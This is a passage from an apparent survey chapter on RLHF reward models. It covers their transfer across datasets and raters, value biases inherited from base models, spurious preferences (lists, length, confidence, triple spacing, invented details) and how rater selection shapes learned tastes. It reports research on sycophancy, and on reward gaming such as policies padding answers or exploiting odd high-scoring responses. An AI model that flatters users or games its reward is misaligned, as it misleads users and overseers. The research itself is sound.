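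Moving from Reddit to news changes the subject but keeps the task, the research team and its definition of a good summary. Later tests changed more at once. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on the others in the same category. They mainly wanted to know whether a large model can learn from a smaller one, so they trained a small reward model on the original labels and used it to label new pairs for a model with 8 billion parameters.

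On the dataset used for training, the large models scored an average of 1.0 point below the best they could have done with original labels. On the other datasets, they fell 6.4 points short. Le and colleagues attribute 1.15 of those points to the small model's labels, so about 5.2 points would have remained even with original labels. A developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the training dataset would have missed nearly all of this loss.

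The loss also varied widely across pairs of datasets. A Qwen reward model trained on HelpSteer3, a recent helpfulness dataset, beat its small teacher by 4.7 points on UltraFeedback but scored 2.6 points below it on Anthropic's helpfulness data, despite a correction that Le and colleagues had designed to improve transfer.

Some of the shortfall may come from differences between the datasets rather than a failure of the reward model. The datasets differ in their prompts, response styles, rating rules and raters' preferences, and Le and colleagues did not separate the effects of these differences. Movva and colleagues found that raters in different datasets can have opposite tastes in jokes and informal language. A reward model that had learned one dataset's tastes perfectly would lose accuracy on a dataset whose raters had the opposite tastes.

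The subjects in the training data also have to overlap with those in the test, and the choices have to be consistent enough to produce clear score gaps. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tested both conditions with four reward models. Each was a final layer on top of an unchanged Llama model, trained on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and all four scored pairs from UltraFeedback. The dataset of Reddit votes covered the test comparisons best, but UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave the highest accuracy because they produced much wider gaps.

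Training can also damage the representations that transfer depends on. Le and colleagues suspected that their models were adapting their hidden states to the details of one dataset and losing more general features, so they added a penalty for moving the hidden states away from those of the base model. For a Llama reward model trained on HelpSteer3, this raised the lead over the small teacher on Anthropic's data from 1.5 points to 8.2. The penalty had to be light, because heavier ones made results worse on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Stopping training early also helped, but less. These results are consistent with base models already representing much of what raters care about across datasets, but they don't prove that the change in hidden states caused the weaker transfer.

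### New raters

The best-known evidence that learned preferences extend to new people comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who tested InstructGPT's reward models on raters the models had not learned from. The models were less than three points less accurate on these new raters than on the original raters. The drop is small but larger than the reported margins of error, which were 0.9 points for the new raters and 0.4 for the original ones.

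Disagreement between raters limits how accurate any single score could be on this test. Given how often these raters agreed, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if all the disagreement comes from evenly split pairs, and the higher one if it is spread equally over every pair. The reward models' accuracy on new raters, just under 70%, is not far below that range, so most of what they had learned was common to the whole team.

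The team was an unusual sample, though. The new raters and the familiar ones were from the same small set of contractors, whom OpenAI had hired through Upwork and Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues selected them partly for how closely their ratings matched the researchers' own, gave them the same detailed instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The test shows that a reward model can predict the choices of one member of such a team from those of the others. It gives little evidence of how well the model would predict the choices of people who were not screened or given the instructions, or whose background and politics differ from the team's.

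OpenAI also hired a second set of contractors, who had not gone through the screening and had rated none of the training data. They preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's about as often as the original team did. But they came from the same hiring services, and the comparison was an easy one. GPT-3 often failed to follow the request at all, so people with quite different tastes could agree that its responses were worse.

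An earlier project shows how a reward model can match its own raters' preferences but not other people's. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people judged the final summaries by the same instructions that raters had followed during training. Stiennon and colleagues report that those raters liked summaries copied straight from the text and often disagreed with the researchers, who thought the summaries were fairly poor. For its own project, Stiennon's team trained raters more closely and checked their work throughout. These raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The closer training and checks made the reward model more useful to OpenAI, but by bringing the raters' judgements closer to those of a few researchers.

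*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measured how much of an individual's taste a general reward model can predict. It contains pairs in which the better response is the one that meets a particular user's stated needs. Without any information about the user, the best general reward models chose correctly 70% to 75% of the time. The paper attributes this to the overlap between personal needs and common ones, such as a clear structure and advice that the user can act on. When the user's criteria were available, accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. General reward models therefore covered about half of the distance between guessing and a nearly perfect result, and the rest required information about the user.

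A pooled reward model cannot adjust its scores to a particular person. *PEBS* (2026) observes that such a model's score describes an average rater who may not correspond to anyone in the data. Training a separate model for each rater would avoid the averaging, but *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) notes that one such proposal leaves open how to score responses for a user who arrives later.

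### Responses unlike any that were rated

Raters usually compare responses that a language model would plausibly write. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on artificial summaries that no policy had produced. The table shows how often each model scored the better summary higher.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
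| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Title of the post | Title of another post from the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences in random order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | Same title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Summary by the post's author | Same summary with "What should I do?" added | 34.3% | 74.5% |

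Both models were very good at recognising who did what to whom and which post a title belonged to. Raters had probably seen many summaries with such mistakes, since language models make them. A doubled title is a much more obvious fault to a person, but the larger model gave it the higher score in about four cases out of ten. Summaries like this were presumably rare in the comparisons, so training had done little to lower their scores.

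The last row of the table comes from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. In about two thirds of cases, the smaller model still scored the summary higher when it ended with a request for advice. Many other posts in the Reddit data do ask for advice, and a good summary of those often ends with the question. The model seems to have applied this pattern here, where it made no sense. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake but did worse on doubled titles, so a stronger base model doesn't score every kind of unfamiliar response more reliably.

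The formula at the start of this section helps explain why such scores can be wrong without looking wrong. A strange response still has a hidden state, which has some similarity to that of every chosen and rejected response in the data. The contributions from these similarities add up to an ordinary number, and you can't tell from it that no rater ever saw anything comparable. This matters most when a policy is being trained to raise the score, because training may move the policy towards these responses.

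### Where the preference data gives no answer

If the base model determines which responses count as similar, two reward models trained on identical choices but built on different base models should still disagree on questions those choices hardly address. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* with one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Probably few raters have ever had to choose between "love" and "freedom" as complete responses.

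Researchers can test every possible answer this short by giving the reward model each token in its vocabulary as the response and ranking the tokens by score. Some of the same researchers had applied this search to ten leading reward models in 2025. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one was built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Across all ten, the choice of base model accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in how their rankings differed.

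Christian and colleagues turned this observation into a statistical test in their 2026 paper. They tested ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For this test they scored only part of the vocabulary, using words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency words concern individual achievement, such as "success" and "ability", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family".

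The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the scores depended on the question as well as the word. The two groups' average rankings were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the group that favoured a kind of word would be higher than a random ranking from the other group about 61% of the time.

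The difference is therefore moderate and relative. In a separate search of the vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included five communion words on average and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Both groups gave high scores to love and friendship, but only the Llama-based models placed words like "Freedom" and "Opportunity" near the top.

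A second dictionary, which covers moral concepts, gave less consistent results. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. On questions about the worst thing, only the difference in care words clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way on both kinds of question, which makes them harder to interpret as values.

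### Tracing the difference to the base models

The ten reward models also differed in their training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues could not tell from the comparison alone where the split came from. They then looked at the base models, before any reward training, and measured the probability that Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 gave to each agency and communion word as an answer to the same questions. The same split appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text, so the preference existed before either instruction training or reward training.

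They also looked for the largest differences between the two families without choosing the words in advance. If p is the probability that Gemma gives to a token and q is the probability that Llama gives to it, the measure is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor gives little weight to tokens that neither model would use, which would otherwise dominate the results. The second is positive when Llama gives the token a higher probability. To check the measure, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered those words.

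In a comparison of the small Llama and Gemma models, the token at the Llama end of the scale was "Freedom", while the token at the Gemma end was a formatting mark, followed by "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion. The gap generally grew with model size, so larger base models are unlikely to remove it.

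### How much preference data it takes to shrink the gap

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data can override these differences by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). They used the same data and training settings for both and searched the whole vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps. It stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and was still there at the end.

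The preference data pulled the two models' rankings towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" in its ranking and lowered communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "decision" and "accuracy". But the rankings had started out different, and training on the same preference data was not enough to make them match.

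The researchers then varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The source of the pairs made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to substantially reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma.

The same amount of data was not enough for every base model. In a smaller follow-up, a reward model built on Qwen leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not narrow during training on Skywork, and it remained after training on 106,000 pairs from the other dataset. The amount of data needed therefore depends on which base models a developer compares. It probably also depends on which values they compare, though these experiments covered only agency and communion.

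One-word answers are unlike most of what people ask an assistant to write, although the 2025 study found similar patterns in responses of several tokens. A policy trained against a Gemma-based reward model might write more about love and friendship than one trained against a Llama-based model, but Christian and colleagues did not train any policies to test this.

Relative to the amount of training data, the gap was largest in a set of publicly released reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had kept the base model's original output layer and added a training term to preserve its ability to write text, so that the scores would carry over better to unfamiliar responses. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may also have preserved the base model's values, though they did not test this separately. The penalty that Le and colleagues used to improve transfer between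 datasets also keeps a reward model close to its base model, and could have the same side effect.

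## Features that reward models favour without good reason

Reward models often score a response higher for being a list, sounding confident or agreeing with the user, even when this makes the response no better. Sometimes raters choose responses for such a feature, and the reward model copies their preference. In other cases, raters choose for something else, such as correctness, and the feature only happens to accompany it, so researchers call it spurious. A few preferences come from the base model instead, as with "Love" and "Freedom".

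A reward model may score lists highly because raters prefer them or because lists happened to accompany correct answers in its training data. The score looks the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. More choices from the same raters will only confirm a preference they really hold, but those raters can correct an accidental association by comparing correct paragraphs with incorrect lists.

### Preferences copied from raters

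The best-known preference that reward models copy from raters is for agreement with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which one the rater chose. It predicted 71.3% of held-out pairs correctly, nearly as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Truthfulness made a response more likely to win, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

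Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared responses that corrected the user with unusually persuasive ones that agreed, which they had selected by sampling 4,096 at a time and keeping the one that another reward model scored highest. The Claude 2 reward model scored the agreeing responses above brief corrections 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that came with an explanation above the agreeing responses, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time.

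Crowdworkers who compared the agreeing responses with the explained corrections also chose the truth more often than not, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing responses did not flatter them. They also had no internet access, so they presumably chose falsehoods because they could not recognise them.

A confident tone can mislead raters in a similar way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the responses, a second marked their errors, and a third rated how assertive they were. Ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that tone swayed the raters, since good answers may also sound more confident.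 But the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones. Crowdworkers also marked factual errors more often in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious responses.

A reward model trained on such judgements would probably learn to reward confidence too.

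More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than many people assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which the user makes a claim. A language model graded each response on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it, and judged whether the claim was valid. In a test of whether it could identify inappropriate agreement, the model matched the majority verdict of human graders 92% of the time. The table shows how often the chosen response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

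| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement more when the user had the facts right than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, as a developer would want. Arena users, however, voted for agreement most strongly when their moral claims were invalid, at least in the language model's judgement. A reward model trained on Arena votes could therefore learn these users' real preference for undeserved agreement.

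However, a reward model can learn to favour agreement even if raters don't value it for its own sake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters may choose agreeable responses because they are correct, and still teach the reward model to score agreement itself more highly.

### Features that only accompanied the better response

Suppose a rater cares only about correctness and values it at 1.5 points. In the responses they compare, every correct answer happens to be a list and every incorrect answer a paragraph. The rater picks the correct list 82% of the time. A reward model would predict these choices equally well however it split the 1.5 points between correctness and list formatting.

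| Points for correctness | Points for a list | Correct list beats incorrect paragraph | Correct paragraph beats incorrect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 82% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 82% | 29% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 82% | 18% |

Only the first row describes the rater, but the data don't favour it over the others because they contain no pairs of the kind in the last column.

Training would probably not settle on the first row either. Each weight changes in proportion to the difference in its feature. Correctness and lists always differ by the same amount here, so their weights change together. If both start at zero, they end at 0.75. An incorrect list then gets the same score as a correct paragraph, although the rater would have preferred the paragraph 82% of the time.

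The result is worse if the base model represents lists more strongly than correctness. Suppose the number in the hidden state that tracks lists is twice as large as the one that tracks correctness. Its weight grows twice as fast and multiplies a number twice as large, so lists contribute four times as many points as correctness. The third row shows this case, in which the incorrect list usually scores higher. This imbalance is plausible because list formatting is visible on the page, while recognising a correct answer may require solving the problem.

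More data of the same kind would not help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data can leave a spurious feature indistinguishable from a relevant one no matter how many pairs a developer collects. The data in this simplified example lack comparisons between correct paragraphs and incorrect lists, and about 20 of these would usually be enough to show that correctness matters more than list formatting.

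Testing the reward model on held-out pairs would not reveal the problem, because every row of the table gives the same predictions for pairs from the original source. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots. A program made the choices using a known rule, so any fault in the learned reward could not be a taste copied from people. In one task, where a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon, a reward model trained on about 52,000 pairs correctly predicted 97.6% of the choices in held-out pairs.

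In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so it gave even higher scores when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head. A robot trained on these scores fed the patient successfully 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true rule.

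### Testing a feature by editing responses

A model does not necessarily rely on every pattern in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this with two language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found ten superficial patterns in the training data that were correlated with particular answers, then edited each pattern out of example sentences to see whether the models' predictions changed. One model relied on nine of the patterns and the other on six, though both were trained on the same data.

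Researchers can test reward models the same way. They make a counterfactual pair, two versions of a response that differ only in one feature, and compare the scores. The effect of the feature is the average difference over n such pairs:

effect = (1/n) × Σ [r(prompt, version with the feature) − r(prompt, version without it)]

In the example above, adding a list to an answer without changing its content would not change the score from the reward model in the first row, but would raise the score from the one in the second row by 0.75. This test can therefore distinguish between the two reward models, which the original data could not.

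This test can be misleading because an edit may change more than the feature. Researchers usually ask a language model to do the editing, and it may also tidy the grammar or alter the tone. To show this, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite every review, changing those that began with a vowel to begin with a consonant, and the reverse. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as if beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

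Reber and colleagues solved this by rewriting the review a second time, so that it began with a vowel again. This version also scored −5.6, because its typos were gone too. They compared the two rewrites with each other, instead of comparing the first with the original, to cancel out the effect of GPT-4o's corrections. The estimated effect of beginning with a vowel stayed near zero across the dataset, even when they added many more typos.

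This correction works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the score independently of the feature. Those assumptions are reasonable for typos but less so for length, because a language model asked to lengthen an answer may add useful details that it would not remove when asked to shorten one.

When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested. They conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from other differences between long and short responses.

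### Comparing reward models with people

An edited pair of answers can show that a reward model favours a feature, but not whether people would favour it too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's for length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and used the double-rewriting method to produce two answers to each that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork collection of preference data, scored the same answers.

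On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

Reward models disagreed with people much more about some features than others. They preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually did too, so the two disagreed in only about 15%. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data, raters had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one response used one. The reward models therefore seem to have learned their preference for lists from people. They preferred flattering agreement about as often as people did, which was in about 50% of pairs, while language models prompted to act as judges preferred it in roughly 75% to 85%.

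Reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the edited pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. In the training data, when only one response contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. People chose jargon less often in the edited pairs, where it came without added expertise. Reward models may therefore favour jargon only because it accompanied knowledgeable answers in the training data. The comparison can't prove this, because different people judged the edited pairs and the training data.

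The way Bharadwaj and colleagues counted preferences also exaggerates small ones. A choice rate of 54.4% corresponds to a score gap of only 0.18. People with this preference would choose the response with jargon in about 54 of 100 otherwise equal pairs, but a reward model that adds 0.18 points for jargon would score that response higher in all 100. A reward model's correlation with a feature could therefore be stronger than people's even if the model has not overestimated their preference. The counting method does not explain why the average correlation was positive for reward models and negative for people.

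### Searching for unsuspected preferences

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested features that researchers already suspected reward models of favouring. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated the search for new ones in Skywork-V2-8B, then the top reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. A language model read several responses to a prompt along with their scores, and suggested features that might account for the differences. Another language model edited responses to add or remove each feature. The search kept the features that raised the score but made an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to choose the response, then generated and tested variations of them. The researchers checked the remaining features on new prompts with three different editing models, to make it less likely that a result came from the way one model edits.

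The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate features. Ten passed the final test, in which the reward model had to reliably favour the feature and the judge had to reliably disfavour it. The strangest was putting three spaces between words. The search reached it from a typo in one of the sampled responses. Adding spelling mistakes or repeating words lowered the score, but adding extra spaces raised it. During the search, triple spacing raised the scores of answers about politics by an average of 0.41 points, while the judge chose the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

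Another confirmed feature was an unsourced quotation from a named official, which raised the reward model's score for answers about events that had never happened. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they tested answers with specific invented details about the event. These details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being chosen under the Bradley-Terry model. The judge chose answers with such details only 16% of the time.

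The origin of these preferences is unclear. Raters may well prefer invented details if they can't check them, and the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues often missed factual errors in assertive answers. But raters seem unlikely to prefer triple spaces. Text with triple spaces is probably rare in preference data, so its higher score may be an accident of how the reward model handles unfamiliar responses.

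An AI judge's choices can also differ from those of human raters. Two of the ten confirmed features were suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, and explaining how to report unethical behaviour to a platform or the police. Many people would approve of both. Wang and colleagues checked by hand that the features seemed undesirable, but did not ask people to choose between the edited responses.

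To find out what the search might miss, the researchers added a fixed bonus to a reward model's scores for responses that opened with a word like "Sure", used section headings or contained lists, and then added random noise. The language model that suggested features could find a planted preference even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when many of the sampled responses had the feature and many did not. Features that language models seldom produce are therefore easy to miss at this stage, though testing variations can still uncover them, as it did with triple spaces.

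*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses counterfactual tests to train a language model that explains why a reward model scored one response above another, and then looks for biases in the explanations.

### Hedged answers and familiar styles

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four recent and one older. Most of the tests used questions with known answers and so needed no judge. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over an incorrect one by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred incorrect answers stated directly to the same answers with a hedge.

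It is reasonable for a reward model to penalise hedging in a correct answer somewhat, since a direct answer is more useful if it is right. But the penalty was often too large, so that an incorrect answer scored higher than the hedged correct one. The models may have learned this from human raters, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers trusted confident answers, but Fein and colleagues collected no human choices that could confirm it.

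They also tested whether reward models favour agreeing with users who suggest a wrong answer. To rule out uncertainty about the right answer, they used only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested nothing. The reward models still favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. A simple edit to the hidden states reduced the penalty for hedging, but no such edit could reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right.

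The scores also depended on which language model a response sounded like. Fein and colleagues measured how closely each of 4,800 responses resembled the writing of ten language models by calculating how probable the response was under each model compared with the others. They then correlated these values with the reward models' scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of particular language models.

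This result is weaker evidence than the others because it doesn't use edited pairs, and some models may both write in a distinctive style and give better answers. But it is what one would expect if raters had often chosen one model's responses for their content, since a reward model could then have learned to reward that model's style as well as its better answers.

### When length is a fair sign of quality

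Researchers have studied length more than any other feature in this group. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that rewarding a policy only for longer responses reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in the three settings it tested. It traced the bias towards length mainly to reward models, which easily picked it up from preference data. Length is also the hardest feature to classify, because a preference for it can be reasonable, as it may have been for the news summaries.

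Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if it gives no further information about how good a response is once you know the prompt and the response's other features. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on which other features you take into account.

Suppose raters care only about completeness and pick the more complete response 82% of the time. The longer response is the more complete one in 80% of pairs, so it wins 69% of the time overall. A reward model that could not detect completeness would have to predict the raters' choices from length, and would do well to give the longer response a lead of 0.81 points. A reward model that could detect completeness would learn that length adds nothing, from the 20% of pairs where the shorter response is more complete. Whether length is a fair sign of quality or a spurious one therefore depends on what else the reward model can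 detect. Even for the weaker model, length is a fair sign only while longer responses tend to be more complete, and a policy can easily break that link by padding its answers.

A fair test of length therefore has to vary length while holding constant any qualities it might indicate. Fein and colleagues ran such a test on school mathematics problems. They took correct solutions averaging 171 words and had a language model expand them to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. They paired both versions with incorrect solutions of about 184 words. A reward model that is unaffected by length should choose the correct solution equally often whether it is short or long.

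The older reward model chose the long version of the correct solution far more often than the short one. Several of the newer models did the reverse, and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues think this curation overcorrected. A user may reasonably prefer a shorter solution, but not if it gives the wrong answer.

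Whether a feature is a fair sign of quality can also depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that turning a response into a list changed Skywork-V2-8B's score by an average of only 0.02 across a broad mix of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 when users asked how to do an everyday task. A test that averaged over all prompts would have missed this preference. Numbered steps are often the best format for instructions, so the preference is probably justified in part.

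## How the choice of raters shapes the learned signal

A pooled reward model learns from all raters' comparisons together, with no information about who made each one. Raters' own tastes influence their choices, and in many projects they also write the prompts, so they decide which subjects the reward model learns about. Training usually gives each comparison the same weight, so a rater who completes a thousand comparisons has ten times the influence of one who completes a hundred.

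The number of raters matters too. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared their Community Alignment dataset with HH-RLHF and PRISM in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The last column of the table adds the calculated range in which the share of raters with a certain taste would usually fall if one person in five had that taste and the developer picked raters at random.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Comparisons per rater | Share of raters with the taste |
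|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | about 1,470 (average) | 13% to 27% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 (median) | 18% to 22% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 (median) | 19% to 21% |

For a team of 40, about the size of the one OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, the range is 7% to 33%. Two developers who recruited such teams in the same way could end up with noticeably different reward models. Collecting more comparisons from the same 40 people would not help, because it would only measure that team's tastes more precisely.

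### Who asks about what

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues studied how much it matters who gives the feedback. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, which supplies paid participants for research and AI development. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity, but the full dataset still had too many white, Western and educated people.

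Participants first answered a survey about their background and values. Most then had six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial. Up to four models from a set of 21 answered each opening prompt in about 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

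Different groups tended to raise different subjects. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and people born outside the United States asked about abortion less than Americans did. Kirk and colleagues tested many links between identity and topic, and 11% were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance alone. Still, every topic included prompts from people of many backgrounds.

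A reward model reads the prompt as well as the response, so it can learn different tastes for different subjects. If older raters write most of the travel prompts, their tastes will have more influence on how the model scores travel advice, even if the whole team is balanced by age.

The models' rankings also changed with the raters' location. A small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, while a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States. Some of this movement is probably chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that the top ten changed a great deal between random samples of 100 people. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects and worse in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

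### Letting one group choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew samples of participants, found the model each sample rated highest, and checked how much other people liked it. Small samples were more likely to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly. In the American data, samples of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the population less well than those picked by representative samples of 100 people.

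When a sample of 100 white participants made the choices, the average rating across the whole population was slightly higher than with a representative sample, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white sample.

No sample of raters could have picked a model that suited everyone. Even the model American participants liked best won only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others. Kirk and colleagues were choosing between finished models, not training a reward model, but a reward model trained on pooled ratings has the same limit.

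### Different groups rating the same responses

PRISM participants mostly rated answers to their own prompts, which makes it hard to separate their tastes from the topics they chose. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, avoided this by drawing all the material from one pool of 1,761 prompts with responses. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a language model without safety training. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, again through Prolific, and each rated five responses for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness.

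Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression that controlled for the other characteristics, and they appear to describe the odds of giving a higher rating. If so, an 18% reduction would turn a 50% chance of a higher toxicity rating into about 45%.

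Ali and colleagues then trained separate language models on each group's ratings, using a method that learns directly from preferences without a reward model. They repeated the experiment with seven base models. Models trained on women's ratings wrote responses that were 3.5 points less toxic, on a 100-point scale, than those of models trained on men's ratings. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6. An AI judge that had agreed with human experts 85% of the time measured these differences.

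These results are the most direct evidence here that changing the raters changes the trained model, but the differences are small, and members of the same group often disagreed. Agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Tastes that the responses leave no room for

Raters can only reveal tastes on which the responses differ, as PRISM and Community Alignment illustrate. To find out which values language models' responses leave out, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between responses that the researchers had selected to express different values. Some responses were secular and others traditional, and some stressed self-expression while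 others stressed economic and physical security. Within every country, people's preferences varied widely on both dimensions.

The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models. Nearly all the English answers were on the secular, self-expressive side, which covered only 41% of the participants. When a model wrote four responses to a request, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average.

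Zhang and colleagues next had an AI judge choose between responses to PRISM's prompts as if every rater held the same value, such as traditionalism. Training on PRISM's original responses barely moved a language model towards that value, even though the judge always favoured it. When they replaced the responses with deliberately diverse sets like those in Community Alignment, the trained models beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

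### Comparing scores with survey answers

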